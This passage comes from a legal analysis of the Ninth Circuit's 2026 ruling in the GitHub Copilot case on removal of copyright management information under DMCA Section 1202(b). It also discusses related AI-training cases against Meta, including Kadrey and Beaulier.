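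*Appellants' Reply Brief* denied that the programmers wanted any such right. It said that nobody has to add CMI to a new work and that "Blurred Lines" would not violate the statute. By this point the two sides largely agreed on what Section 1202(b) prohibits, but they disagreed on whether the complaint described a violation.

The programmers made a good logical point that differences in a copy do not show that nobody removed its notice, even though an identical copy without the notice suggests that someone did. A thief who tears out a book's copyright page and its last chapter has still removed the copyright page. Quoting another appeals court, the programmers wrote that treating the differences as proof that nothing was removed "confuses the sufficient with the necessary".

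The plaintiffs' lawyers still needed a reason to believe that a removal had taken place. They relied on *Friedman v. Live Nation* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit allowed a jury to infer removal because the defendant's photographs exactly matched those in the plaintiff's book. That inference is strong for photographs, since anyone who has an exact copy must have got it, directly or indirectly, from another copy. It is weaker for a model that can produce matching text by predicting it. The lawyers also argued that Copilot's duplicate filter, which can link a suggestion to the matching public code and its licence, proved that Copilot was reproducing existing work. But such a filter compares finished text with other text, so it can show that two passages match but not how the second was produced.

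GitHub and Microsoft also made an argument based on *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018), which did not depend on the meaning of "remove". In that case, photographers sued over software that lost the metadata of property photographs when it shrank them. The Ninth Circuit ruled against the photographers because they had shown only a general possibility that the missing metadata would help somebody infringe. GitHub and Microsoft argued that the programmers had shown no more than that, and that reusing a few lines of functional code would seldom infringe anyway. Tigar had rejected this argument in 2023, partly because he thought the *Stevens* test belonged later in a case, after the parties have gathered evidence.

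### The outside briefs

Six groups that were not parties to the case filed amicus briefs to advise the court. The list of filings shows one brief supporting the programmers, from the Authors Guild, the Association of American Publishers, the News/Media Alliance and an international publishers' group. Publishers put a title, an author's name and a copyright notice on almost everything they sell, and several news publishers were already suing OpenAI under Section 1202(b). They had a lot to lose from a rule that let a defendant avoid liability by changing a comma. ACT | The App Association, which represents app developers, supported neither side.

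The other four briefs supported the defendants, but for different reasons. Electronic Frontier Foundation and Public Knowledge (2025), two digital rights groups, defended the identicality rule itself. They valued it because it is objective and lets a court dismiss weak claims before the defendant has paid for years of litigation. People who make fair use of a work often leave out its CMI, for instance when they quote a book in a review. They should win in the end, but the threat of statutory damages may persuade them to settle first. The groups described an industry of copyright trolls who make their living from such settlements.

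Their examples show the limits of using the identicality rule to screen out claims. One was an image search engine that displays thumbnails of other people's pictures without their CMI, which the Ninth Circuit has twice held to be fair use. But a thumbnail is the whole picture at a smaller size. The rule protects the search engine only if resizing a picture makes the copy non-identical, and a rule that strict would also protect the publisher who adds an exclamation mark to Orwell's text.

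The *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) from two technology trade groups, Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, dealt mainly with the incentives to sue. The groups predicted that, without the rule, plaintiffs would add a CMI claim to almost every infringement suit. Plaintiffs could bring that claim without registering their copyright and collect damages for each violation, whereas statutory damages for infringement are set per work. The groups called the result a "super-copyright" and expected it to discourage lawful speech and the development of generative AI. The Copilot case gives them some support, since the programmers brought a CMI claim with no infringement claim.

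Authors Alliance (2025), a non-profit for authors who want their work to circulate widely, took the opposite side from the Authors Guild. According to the programmers' lawyers, it was among those who warned that a looser rule would make merely creating a derivative work a violation. A group of intellectual property professors also backed the defendants. But *Appellants' Reply Brief* notes, citing the professors' brief, that the defendants and their supporters accepted that superficial changes do not prevent liability.

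### The argument of February 11, 2026

At the hearing in San Francisco, the programmers' lawyers urged the court to hold that the DMCA does not require an identical copy. The panel was sceptical, according to Miller and Robertson's *Developers asking to revive US copyright claim against AI companies* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Suit Over Github, AI Coding Tool Vexes Ninth Circuit* (2026) reported that the judges questioned where to draw the legal lines.

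Those lines are hard to draw even without a language model. Suppose one programmer copies Roe's whole file and then deletes the header, while another copies only the function into a new file. Both end up with the same text. The first has plainly removed CMI, but the second has left Roe's file untouched and looks more like the company that sold the lecture notes. If a court treats them differently, liability depends on whether a programmer deleted the header after copying it or never copied it. If it treats them alike, anyone who quotes a passage without its copyright notice may have removed CMI.

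The defendants disagreed with each other about a borderline case, *Murphy v. Millennium Radio* (2011), in which a radio station used a magazine photograph after someone had cropped out the photographer's credit. GitHub and Microsoft cited the case as an example of removal. OpenAI also cited it, but noted that the court had declined to decide whether the cropping was a removal.

### Bersh's proposal: exact matches only

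In March 2026, while the judges were considering the appeal, Larissa Bersh proposed in the *Stanford Law Review* that courts limit language models' liability under Section 1202(b) to exact matches. A judge could apply her test by comparing two pieces of text, without learning how a model works. The test would have excluded most of the programmers' examples, and it would allow output that is only similar to a model's training data.

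An identicality requirement would still leave verbatim output, such as the *Quake III* code, open to claims. Even if most of Copilot's exact matches are boilerplate, so many people use it that a small share of matches to protected code would still create a risk of large damages. The courts would also have to decide how much of a work an output must match, which Tigar's orders left unclear.

An exact-match rule would also create a poor incentive, because a company could reduce its liability by making its model vary each suggestion slightly. A user could then receive Roe's function with one variable renamed and still no credit to Roe. The programmers had accused GitHub of doing much the same thing with Copilot's temperature setting.

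The removal reading avoids this because it does not depend on how close the match is. If a model generates Roe's function but never produces her header, nobody has removed the header, whether the function is identical or has a renamed variable. If a company instead ran a program that deleted copyright notices from the model's suggestions before users saw them, the programmers would have a much better argument, even where the code below the notice differed from the original. The drawback for Roe is that a model could memorise her function and reproduce it exactly for thousands of strangers, without her name, and still not violate Section 1202(b).

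## How the court reached its holding on Copilot's output

On September 16, 2026, a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit adopted the removal reading and upheld Tigar's dismissal of the DMCA claim. Judge Miller wrote the opinion, and neither of the other judges, Sidney Thomas and Stanley Blumenfeld, wrote separately. The court held that, based on the programmers' own allegations, Copilot does not "remove or alter" CMI from a copy of an existing protected work, but creates "new works that never contained that information".

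That sentence is about the moment when Copilot produces code. Court staff call this the "output" theory in their summary, which is attached to the opinion but is not part of the ruling. The programmers also had an "input" theory, that the companies had stripped the notices from code used for training. The panel declined to consider the input theory because the programmers had forfeited it.

### The argument in five steps

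Miller's reasoning on the output theory can be reconstructed like this:

1. Nobody can remove or alter a notice that isn't there. To delete Jane Roe's header, a person needs a file that has the header in it. The same is true of replacing her name with another.
2. The notice must be on a copy of an existing protected work. Roe's published file is such a copy, and so is any duplicate of it.
3. A complaint must therefore contain facts showing that somebody removed or altered a notice on such a copy. Pointing to a similar text without the notice is not enough.
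4. The programmers' complaint describes Copilot as a model that predicts code from statistical patterns.
5. When a model like that emits "essentially verbatim" code, it has generated matching text without a notice. It has not taken a notice off an existing copy, so the complaint does not describe a violation.

Steps 4 and 5 follow Miller's description of Copilot and his statement of the holding. Step 3 comes from a sentence of the opinion quoted in *Doe v. Github* (2026), a commentary by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), one of the two trade groups that filed a joint brief for the defendants. The quoted sentence contains the word "therefore", so the test follows from an earlier point. Steps 1 and 2 are an inference about what that point was, based on the holding and the wording of the statute.

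The phrase "copy of an existing protected work" sets three requirements. Roe's work must exist before the act she complains about. Copyright must protect it, which is doubtful for three lines of arithmetic. The notice must have been on a copy, meaning an object such as a file, rather than on the function in the abstract. GitHub and Microsoft had drawn this last point from the definition of CMI, and the holding matches their conclusion.

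The part of the opinion that other courts are most likely to quote is the pleading test in step 3, which requires plaintiffs to allege that the defendants "removed or altered CMI from copies of existing protected works". Miller wrote that "merely alleging that a similar or derivative work does not include the CMI" is not enough without facts that show removal or alteration. A derivative work is one based on an earlier work, such as a translation or a film of a novel. If somebody rewrites one of Roe's programs in another programming language, the new version may well be a derivative work, and it may infringe her copyright. But the absence of her header from the new version doesn't show that anyone deleted it.

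A plaintiff can't satisfy the test by writing "the defendants removed my CMI" either. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case accepts the facts in the complaint but not its legal conclusions, and that sentence only repeats the statute. The plaintiff needs to allege specific facts, such as a script that deletes comment lines, an instruction to the engineers who wrote it, or a file that went into a system with its header and came out without one.

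### How a model can match a file without opening it

The complaint supplied the description of Copilot that defeated the claim, a model that continues a prompt with the statistically likeliest code.

Suppose a programmer types the first line of Roe's function, `function toCelsius(f) {`. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word, symbol or fragment of text), selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The rest of the function takes about fifteen tokens. If training has made the model 99% likely to select Roe's token at every step, it will reproduce all fifteen about 86% of the time. At 90%, it will do so about 21% of the time. Otherwise, it selects a different token somewhere, perhaps a new variable name, and the code that follows may still be much like Roe's.

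These percentages are invented, but they show how the same process can produce both a perfect match and a match with "cosmetic" differences. They also suggest why the header is missing. Copilot continues the text from where the programmer stopped typing, and in Roe's file the header comes above that point. The most likely token after the opening of a function is more code, so the model does not output the copyright notice.

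On this account, nobody had a file with a header at the moment of output, which is enough for step 5 even when the match is perfect. The argument depends less on the text being new than on the second half of Miller's phrase, that the text "never contained that information". "New work" is an awkward term for a word-for-word match, which copyright lawyers would normally call a copy of the old work.

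The statistical account was the only detailed explanation of how Copilot works that the programmers' lawyers offered. Because they had pleaded it, they needed further facts to show that Copilot sometimes did something else. The programmers might reply that the judges chose the most convenient description from the complaint, since their lawyers had also written that Copilot finds code and "excises the license terms", which does sound like removal. But that phrase doesn't explain how the program works, and the lawyers had admitted that they did not know how the notices disappeared.

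### What became of the identicality question

Tigar had asked the appeals court whether paragraphs (1) and (3) of Section 1202(b) apply only to identical copies. The panel upheld his dismissal on the ground that no one had removed a notice, so the output claim fails no matter how closely the output matches the original code.

Miller wrote that the panel agreed with the district court that the programmers had not stated a claim, but the two courts gave different reasons. *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub, again* (2024), a post on the AI copyright site ChatGPT Is Eating the World, summarised the district court's rule as covering identical copies but not substantially similar ones. According to CCIA, the Ninth Circuit recognised that its decision "does not automatically immunize substantially similar works".

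These two positions are incompatible, because if Section 1202(b) applied only to identical copies, every work that was merely similar would be immune. Strict identicality is therefore no longer a safe defence in the Ninth Circuit, although this is an inference from CCIA's account of the opinion.

Miller described the DMCA claim as resting on allegations that Copilot sometimes produces "identical copies of code Copilot was trained on", and that this becomes more common "as the model scales". The panel had to assume that the facts in the complaint were true. Even so, a Section 1202(b) claim based on identical output fails if the program generated that output without a notice.

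After Tigar's first dismissal, the programmers' lawyers rewrote the complaint to add the word "identical" and more evidence of exact matches. On the Ninth Circuit's reading, they instead needed facts about how a notice was removed from a copy, which no number of exact matches would have provided.

The ruling also gave the defendants' supporters less than their celebrations imply. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) had defended the identicality rule in its brief. On the day of the ruling, Mullin (2026) wrote for the foundation in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* that the court had agreed with that brief. During the appeal, EFF (2025) had explained that courts adopted the rule on the theory that Section 1202 applies when someone removes CMI from an existing work, "not when it's simply missing from a new one". The panel did accept that theory, but if CCIA's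 account is right, it did not accept the strict rule that district courts had derived from it.

The programmers' hypothetical publisher of *1984* would escape liability under the strict rule but not under the Ninth Circuit's test, because the publisher started with a copy that had the CMI on it.

The holding is closer to the argument of Authors Alliance, which told the court that Section 1202(b) does not cover new adaptations because nobody has "removed or altered" CMI from a copy of the existing work. But its brief also described the provision as applying to "exact copies or large excerpts", a limit that the court's pleading test does not contain. If a person deletes the notice from a file and rewrites half the code below it, the provision would not apply under the brief's description but could still apply under the court's test.

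The holding on output doesn't depend on fair use, and the panel refused to hear the theory about training. CCIA, which had argued in a joint brief that training on public code is fair use, nevertheless made the broadest claim about the ruling, announcing in a headline that the Ninth Circuit had saved AI training. Later in the same article, it more accurately acknowledged that AI-generated code can still lead to liability under copyright law or the DMCA.

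### Why the distribution claim failed too

In stating the holding, Miller cited paragraph (1) of Section 1202(b), which bans removing or altering CMI. The programmers had also sued under paragraph (3), which bans knowingly distributing works whose CMI someone has removed. The panel affirmed the dismissal of both claims, and its pleading test refers to "section 1202" without distinguishing between the paragraphs.

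The distribution claim would fail along with the other because paragraph (3) requires the distributor to know that CMI "has been removed or altered". If Copilot writes Roe's function from scratch, and nobody has taken her header off any copy, GitHub can't know of a removal when it sends the function to a customer, because none happened. This explanation is an inference from the statute, and it relies only on the panel's finding that Copilot's output never had the notice.

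Paragraph (3) does give plaintiffs one argument that paragraph (1) does not, because the person who distributes the work can be someone other than the person who removed the notice, and the two acts can be years apart. Suppose an engineer deleted Roe's header while preparing her file for training, and the finished model later emitted her function. Nobody would have removed anything at the moment of output, but Roe could argue that the company distributed a copy of her work knowing that its CMI had been removed earlier.

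She would face at least two difficulties. She would have to persuade a court that the model's output counts as a copy of the work whose header the engineer deleted, even though the model generated it afresh. She would also have to prove actual knowledge of the removal, which is easier if the company ordered it than if a contractor's software did it unnoticed. But her argument starts from the input theory, which the panel would not consider. The ruling therefore defeats a paragraph (3) claim where the only alleged removal is the absence of a notice from the output. It is weaker authority where the plaintiff can prove an earlier deletion.

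The pleading test is also flawed because it requires an allegation that "defendants" removed or altered the CMI, which could cause trouble if courts apply it literally. Under paragraph (3), a website that knowingly distributes code without its notice is liable even if someone else removed the notice. Congress would hardly have needed a separate paragraph for distributors if it had meant to reach only those who also removed the CMI. Nobody in the Copilot case appears to have relied on a removal by an outsider, so the panel had little reason to word its test with that situation in mind. A later court could reasonably read the test as requiring a removal by someone, plus whatever the particular paragraph requires of the defendant.

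### Similarity as evidence

CCIA reports that, in the court's view, similarities between two works can still be circumstantial evidence that somebody removed the CMI. This means a judge or jury could infer the removal from the similarities even if nobody observed it directly.

This makes it seem strange at first that the panel dismissed the programmers' claim before they could gather more evidence. They already had outputs that nearly matched their files and, in one case, a test with no stated difference from the original. If similarity is evidence of removal, they had plenty of evidence.

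Whether a match shows copying depends on what else could explain it. In *Friedman v. Live Nation*, the photography case the programmers cited, hardly anything else could, because two photographers almost never take exactly the same picture.

Suppose a judge begins by thinking it equally likely that the defendant copied a photograph and that the defendant took a new one. The chance of an exact match is perhaps 99% if the defendant copied it, and perhaps one in ten thousand if the defendant took a new one. After seeing an exact match, the judge should think copying 9,900 times as likely as taking a new photograph.

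Suppose the judge is comparing two explanations of a Copilot suggestion. Either Copilot fetched Roe's file and deleted the header, or it had memorised her function and generated it token by token. A close match is about 99% likely if Copilot fetched the file, but it may be 90% likely if Copilot had memorised the function. The match therefore favours fetching by a factor of only about 1.1, which barely helps the judge choose between the two. It is still very good evidence that Copilot did not arrive at the code independently of Roe.

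These figures are also made up, and the second comparison assumes that the model had memorised the function. The programmers could hardly object to that assumption, because they had cited research on memorisation to show that identical output was likely. Citing that research strengthened the explanation that involves no removal.

Differences between the output and the original are also evidence. A program that only deletes headers would not change a variable name or introduce a new mistake, so such changes suggest that Copilot generated the code rather than deleting the header from a copy. Tigar's comparison of the texts therefore had some value, because the differences made it harder to infer that somebody had removed a notice, though they couldn't rule it out.

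The complaint's breadth didn't help the plaintiffs either. The Northern District of California's *Doe 1 v. GitHub, Inc* (2024) quotes its definition of a "modification", which covered both a nearly identical copy with "semantically insignificant variations" and a modified copy that "recreates the same algorithm". Copyright doesn't protect algorithms, and two competent programmers may well use the same one. A matching algorithm is therefore poor evidence of copying, let alone of someone deleting a header.

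So the concession and the dismissal are consistent. It is harder to say whether the panel should have ended the claim so early. A plaintiff who has not yet seen the defendant's documents is supposed to need only a plausible account. In *Starr v. Baca* (2011), the Ninth Circuit held that a complaint survives if both sides offer plausible explanations of the same facts. The programmers could argue that deletion was one plausible explanation for the missing notices, and that only GitHub and OpenAI knew whether it was the right one.

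The plaintiffs' best evidence for this was their allegation that the companies had changed Copilot after its launch so that it no longer regularly produced licence text and copyright notices. That allegation concerns the notices themselves and is more useful than another matching function. Miller didn't mention it when he described how Copilot works.

Even so, the change could have more than one explanation. The companies might have trained the model further so that it became less likely to generate notices. In that case there was no notice to delete, just as there is none when a person decides not to write one. Or they might have added a filter that deleted notices from finished suggestions before users saw them. That would be deletion in the ordinary sense, but the programmers would still have to show that the deleted text was CMI on a copy of an existing protected work. GitHub could answer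 that the notice had been part of a newly generated text, and that some of Copilot's early notices were inaccurate. The holding doesn't settle that dispute, because the panel did not read the complaint as describing such a filter.

The dismissal is defensible given the complaint the programmers wrote. Their description of Copilot explained the matches without any removal of notices, and they did not plead a specific mechanism by which removal would have produced them. But the concession about similarity helps plaintiffs much less against the makers of language models than against a human copyist. When a model memorises its training data, memorisation can always explain a match, and that explanation is innocent in the narrow sense that nobody removed a notice. Plaintiffs in later cases will need other kinds of evidence as well.

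### Four versions of Roe's function

Roe's temperature function illustrates the limits of the test. In this example, her file still begins with her name and the MIT notice, but it is longer than the version shown earlier, so copyright protects it. The table gives the result under Section 1202(b) in four situations and marks the one the court decided.

| What happens | Did someone remove or alter the header on an existing copy? | Result under Section 1202(b) | Basis |
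|---|---|---|---|
| A person copies the file and deletes the header | Yes | The claim can proceed | Inference from the pleading test |
| Copilot emits the same function without the header | No, on the programmers' account of Copilot | The claim fails | Decided |
| A search tool returns a stored file minus its header | Yes, if the tool deletes it | The claim can probably proceed | Inference |
| A model emits the function under a header with the wrong name | No | The claim probably fails | Inference |

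Even where a claim can proceed, Roe still has to prove the defendant's state of mind.

**A person deletes the header.** This is the ordinary violation Congress had in mind. The person starts with a copy that has Roe's notice and ends with one that doesn't. If they publish the result, they also break the MIT License's condition for using the code, so it should not be hard to identify an infringement that the deletion helps to hide.

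Roe may never find the edited file or a witness to the edit, only the function in a stranger's repository, with her comments and a spelling mistake she made in 2020. A judge can infer from the spelling mistake that the stranger had her file. The panel allowed this use of similarity, which is much more persuasive here than it was against Copilot. But if the stranger copied only the function and never the header, the opinion's test does not expressly settle whether anyone "removed" the header.

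The panel decided the situation in which Copilot emits Roe's function. She has no claim under Section 1202(b) if she can allege only that a model generated her code without her copyright notice, whether the output matches her code exactly or differs by a renamed variable. The holding concerns only the DMCA. The programmers' contract claims over the missing attribution were never part of the appeal.

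The decision also depends on what the complaint said about Copilot. If another plaintiff had evidence that a coding assistant sometimes looks up a file and copies from it, the panel's description of Copilot would not fit that assistant, and the plaintiff could argue for a different result.

**A search tool returns a stored file.** The tool's operator keeps a copy of Roe's file with the header on it. When a user searches for a temperature converter, the software deletes the comment lines and displays the rest. This closely matches the pleading test because the program removes the notice from an existing copy. The operator might still escape liability if the result links to Roe's page and names her there, since it would be hard to show that the deletion hides or helps any infringement.

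A harder case is a similar tool that displays only ten lines around the user's search term, when Roe's header is thirty lines further up. The tool shows a part of the file that doesn't include the header, but it hasn't deleted the header. The photograph in *Falkner v. General Motors* left out the muralist's signature in much the same way, and General Motors defeated the muralist's Section 1202 claim in the trial court. The Ninth Circuit's test gives the operator a decent argument but leaves unclear when showing part of a copy amounts to removing the notice from it.

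The first search tool might show its user exactly what Copilot shows, which is Roe's function without her name. Roe's possible claim depends on what the program did before it displayed the text, which she can't observe from outside.

The distinction would be less clear if a model's parameters contained a copy of her file. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) expect courts to treat a model as containing a copy of a work only when users can extract it fairly easily. A function that Copilot reproduces whenever someone types the first line might meet that standard. Copilot would then be more like the search tool, because it would already contain a copy.

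That would still not show a removal. If the model had memorised the header along with the function, both would remain in its parameters after it produced the function alone. The model would be more like the tool that displays ten lines from the middle of a file. Roe would have answered the objection that there was no existing copy, but she would still have to explain how leaving part of that copy out of the output removes anything from the copy.

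Suppose Copilot outputs Roe's function under a false notice, "Copyright (c) 2020 Acme". If a person had edited her file to add that line, it would be an alteration. If a model generated the header and the function together, it probably isn't, since no existing header was changed. The reasoning that excuses a missing notice therefore seems to excuse a false one too, though the false notice may hurt Roe more, because a user who sees Acme's name has no reason to look for the real author.

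Section 1202(a) fits this situation better. It prohibits providing or distributing false CMI, even if no one has removed or altered a true notice, but only when the person knows the information is false and intends to help or hide infringement. A company whose model generates a false name will rarely have both the knowledge and the intent. The programmers had brought a claim under Section 1202(a), but according to Knowing Machines, Tigar dismissed it in May 2023 together with the claim about distributing altered CMI, and neither was before the Ninth Circuit.

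The panel's sentence about what plaintiffs must allege "under section 1202" is too broad if it also covers false notices. Section 1202(a) can apply even when someone invents a copyright notice for a work that never had one.

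## The claim about notices stripped from training data

Under the input theory, the companies downloaded files like Jane Roe's with the header in place, then deleted the header while preparing the files for training. The violation would be complete at that point, even if the finished model never reproduced a line of her code.

This theory fits the words of Section 1202(b) much better than the output theory does. A downloaded file is a copy of an existing work in the ordinary sense, and a program that deletes the notice at the top has removed CMI. These are the kind of facts that plaintiffs must plead under the Ninth Circuit's test. The theory would probably satisfy even the strict identicality rule, because a file missing only its header is otherwise identical to the original.

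### Where a header could disappear

Roe's file would go through several steps on its way from GitHub into a model, and in most of them her header could get lost or separated from the code.

1. During collection, a company copies public repositories onto its own servers. If it copies Roe's file whole, her header comes along. If it copies only files that contain code, it leaves behind the separate LICENSE file with the full terms. The company could say that it omitted those terms rather than removing them, since they were never on its copy. That answer is weaker if it copied the whole repository first and threw the LICENSE file away afterward.
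2. Cleaning means discarding text that would teach the model little. A script might delete every comment, or look for the word "copyright" and delete the lines around it. Either way it takes Roe's header off the company's copy of her file, which is removal in the plainest sense.
3. Deduplication means deleting repeated material. If the collection contains forty copies of Roe's file, a program might delete thirty-nine of them whole, and the last one keeps its header. A program that looks for repeated passages could do more damage. The text of the MIT License appears in a vast number of files, so the program might keep one instance and delete the others, leaving the code below them without its terms.
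4. Conversion to tokens replaces each fragment of text with a number. The header becomes a string of numbers in front of the numbers for the function, and a program can usually turn them all back into the original text. The company may then cut long files into pieces of a fixed length, which can put the header in one piece and a function in another. But cutting a book in half also leaves the title page on only one half, and it would be odd to say that someone had removed the title page.
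5. During training, a program adjusts the model's parameters so that it predicts the tokens in the files more accurately. The files don't change. If Roe's header is still in them, the model learns to predict the header too.

The input theory therefore depends mostly on whether cleaning or deduplication removed the notices. If a header remains after both steps and the model still omits it from a suggestion, the plaintiff must rely on the output theory.

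Copilot's early output included licence text and copyright notices, which weakens the programmers' claim that the companies stripped notices from the training data. If the companies had stripped every notice, the model would have had no such text to learn from. They may have stripped only some of the notices, or they may have trained a later version on stripped files. The second possibility would explain why Copilot mostly stopped producing notices, but further training or a filter on the output would explain it equally well.

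### A theory that arrived on appeal

The programmers' lawyers put the input theory on the first page of *Appellants' Opening Brief*. They called the lawsuit "a heartland DMCA case" and accused the companies of copying whole files and stripping the CMI from them to train Copilot. They also noted that programmers typically put this information at the top of every source file, so anyone who copied whole files would have copied the notices too.

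But the plaintiffs asked the court to decide only whether Section 1202(b) requires an identical copy. The theory that notices were stripped from training data was more relevant to their fallback argument, that Judge Tigar should have let the claim proceed even under his identicality standard. For that argument, they cited *Kadrey v. Meta* and The Intercept's case against OpenAI, which both concern copyright management information removed before training.

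OpenAI accused the programmers of changing their case after persuading the Ninth Circuit to hear an appeal about output. Its lawyers objected that the programmers alleged removal "at some unspecified point in time and through some unspecified process", and that the complaint did not include a theory about input. They also quoted Tigar, who had said at the first hearing on a motion to dismiss that the case "is not about training". GitHub and Microsoft likewise argued that the programmers had never pleaded the theory and had waived it.

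OpenAI's second objection was about standing. The only remedy the programmers still wanted under the DMCA was an injunction, and OpenAI argued that no court order could redress an injury from training. This has some force because an injunction governs future conduct and can't undo a deletion from years ago. The programmers could respond that a court may also order a party to modify or destroy a product involved in a violation. But they would then have to explain how changing today's Copilot repairs the harm done by deleting a header from a training file.

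The programmers were still making this argument at the February 2026 hearing. According to Eslinger (2026), in *9th Circ. Mulls DMCA Claim Against Microsoft And OpenAI*, they claimed that the companies had stripped CMI from code before using it to develop Copilot.

The panel refused to hear the theory because the programmers had forfeited it, meaning they failed to raise it in time, unlike waiver, which is deliberate. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reports that the court ruled the programmers had not given sufficient notice that they wanted to pursue a theory about inputs.

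Both groups of defendants had answered the theory in their briefs, but an appeals court reviews what a trial judge decided, and Tigar had never ruled on whether anyone stripped notices from the training files. If the programmers had pleaded the theory clearly in 2022, the defendants could have challenged it then, and Tigar could have told the programmers which facts were missing. The complaint's phrase about Copilot "excising" licence terms doesn't help them much, because it describes what Copilot does for a user, not what the companies did to their training files.

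Because the programmers forfeited the input theory, the Ninth Circuit didn't decide whether it was valid. Other plaintiffs can still plead it in the same courts, and defendants can't cite the Copilot ruling as a decision that deleting notices before training is lawful. The five programmers are in a worse position because Tigar permanently dismissed their DMCA claim and the panel upheld the dismissal.

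The plaintiffs may have kept training out of the case at the start because of fair use. Their lawyers had chosen claims that they hoped would avoid a fight over that defence, and AI developers rely on it most heavily to defend copying for training. *Kadrey v. Meta* shows that fair use can defeat a claim about training data even when nobody disputes that the company removed CMI.

### Kadrey v. Meta: no infringement to conceal

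A group of authors, including Richard Kadrey and Ta-Nehisi Coates, sued Meta for using their books to train Llama, its language model. They brought an input claim under Section 1202(b)(1), arguing that Meta's removal of CMI from the books would conceal an infringement. Without the CMI, they argued, Llama was less likely to produce copyright notices in its output, and so less likely to reveal that Meta had trained it on copyrighted books.

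On June 25, 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled that Meta's copying of these authors' books for training was fair use. Two days later he rejected the DMCA claim in the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Meta's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025). His main argument is short:

1. Section 1202(b)(1) applies only if the person removing CMI knows, or has reason to know, that this will help or hide an infringement.
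2. Under Section 107 of the copyright title, a fair use "is not an infringement of copyright".
3. Meta's copying was a fair use.
4. Removing the CMI therefore could not have furthered an infringement.

He also argued from the law's purpose that Congress would hardly have protected fair users from infringement claims only to make them liable under the DMCA for removing "some boilerplate". Section 1202 also carries criminal penalties for wilful violations committed for profit, and he found it inconceivable that someone could commit a crime by furthering a lawful use.

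The authors suing Meta relied on a 2015 decision in *Murphy v. Millennium Radio*, the case about the photographer's missing credit. A federal court in New Jersey had held there that a person can violate Section 1202(b) by removing CMI to further a fair use, partly because the statute doesn't require an infringement to occur. Chhabria agreed that no infringement has to occur, but thought the New Jersey court had overlooked whether the intended use would infringe if carried out. If someone deletes Roe's header to help a friend pirate her program and the friend loses interest, the planned copying would still have been an infringement. Meta carried out its copying, and Chhabria considered it lawful.

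The New Jersey court had also reasoned that a person can intend to help an infringement that never happens. Chhabria responded by citing Ninth Circuit precedent that an infringer who reasonably believes a use is fair has not infringed wilfully. He thought that if a reasonable belief rules out that kind of intent, an actual fair use should too, at least where the defendant also believed the use was fair.

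Bersh (2026) reads the statute as providing no fair use defence. That is hard to reconcile with the result in *Kadrey*, but Chhabria didn't need a separate defence. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant knew, or had reason to know, that the removal would help or hide an infringement, and he treated fair use as defeating that element. This seems the better reading where the only infringement the plaintiff alleges is the training itself.

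A programmer could instead allege infringement by Copilot's users. The Copilot programmers' lawyers claimed that stripping the notices would conceal the companies' own infringement and also "facilitate Copilot users' infringement". Suppose Copilot gives a stranger one of Roe's longer programs without her name, and the stranger sells it as part of a closed product. That sale may infringe her copyright even if training on her code was fair use.

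Roe would still have to connect the stranger's infringement to the deletion. In a footnote, Chhabria assumed for the sake of argument that Meta had unlawfully redistributed the authors' books over a file-sharing network, as they had also alleged. He wrote that the DMCA claim would still fail because there was no evidence that notices in Llama's output would have revealed the file-sharing. Roe would similarly need evidence that Copilot would have shown her name to the stranger if the company had left her header in the training data. That is doubtful if Copilot continues from the first line of a function and her header belongs further up the file.

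The obstacle also depends on the evidence in each case. The technology lawyer Barry Sookman (2025) quotes Chhabria's finding that the authors had presented "no meaningful evidence on market dilution at all". Market dilution here means a flood of AI-generated books reducing demand for theirs. Chhabria ruled for Meta "on this record" and, according to the law firm Perkins Coie, suggested that later plaintiffs might do better with evidence of market harm. If such a plaintiff defeats the fair use defence, this objection to the DMCA claim also fails. Programmers who give their code away may find lost sales harder to prove than novelists do.

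In June 2026 the authors asked Chhabria to authorise an appeal of the fair use ruling, according to MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026). They argued that judges had already answered the question differently, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. If an appeals court reversed the fair use ruling, the DMCA order would lose its basis.

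The case continues on other claims. In the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Leave to File Fourth Amended Complaint*, Chhabria let the authors revise their complaint again, mainly to add a claim of contributory infringement, or helping others to infringe. He also moved the publisher Entrepreneur Media's trial, the first among the related cases against Meta, to May 3, 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026). On October 28, 2026, he ruled that three more suits by authors are related to *Kadrey* and directed their transfer to him, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria finds the Hobbs, Older and Sheard author suits against Meta* (2026).

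### Beaulier v. Meta: removal as a side effect

Austin Beaulier, a 3D artist, published digital models on sites such as Sketchfab under Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a work on conditions such as giving credit. On Sketchfab he also used a "NoAI" tag to tell automated programs not to collect his work for AI training. He sued Meta in March 2026. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Beaulier v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), he alleged that Meta had found his models through an academic dataset, downloaded them and converted them into training inputs that kept the shapes but not the credits or licence terms.

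On August 26, 2026, Judge Charles Breyer, of the same district court as Chhabria and Tigar, dismissed the case but found that Beaulier had adequately alleged three of the four elements of a claim under paragraph (1). These were that the tag and the licensing details were CMI, that Meta's process had removed them, and that Meta had the required grounds for knowledge. This finding supports the input theory's basic idea that a company can remove CMI from an existing copy while preparing it for training.

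The claim in *Beaulier v. Meta Platforms Inc* (2026) failed because Section 1202(b) requires removal of CMI to be intentional. By Beaulier's own account, Meta converted the files to make them usable for training and put every file through the same process. Breyer compared this to cropping photographs into thumbnails, which can cut off a credit unintentionally. He held that an unintended side effect of a uniform process is not intentional removal. The complaint had accused Meta of "removal or failure to preserve" CMI, but Section 1202(b) doesn't forbid failing to preserve it.

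Bersh had complained a few months earlier that courts applied the intent requirement too loosely to limit the statute, but Breyer applied it strictly enough to end the claim. A company that knows its software will delete a million names might still escape liability if it runs the software for another purpose. This seems generous to Meta, since people are usually taken to intend results they know are certain. But paragraph (1) requires intentional removal as well as knowledge about infringement, so a judge has some reason to consider the purpose of the process.

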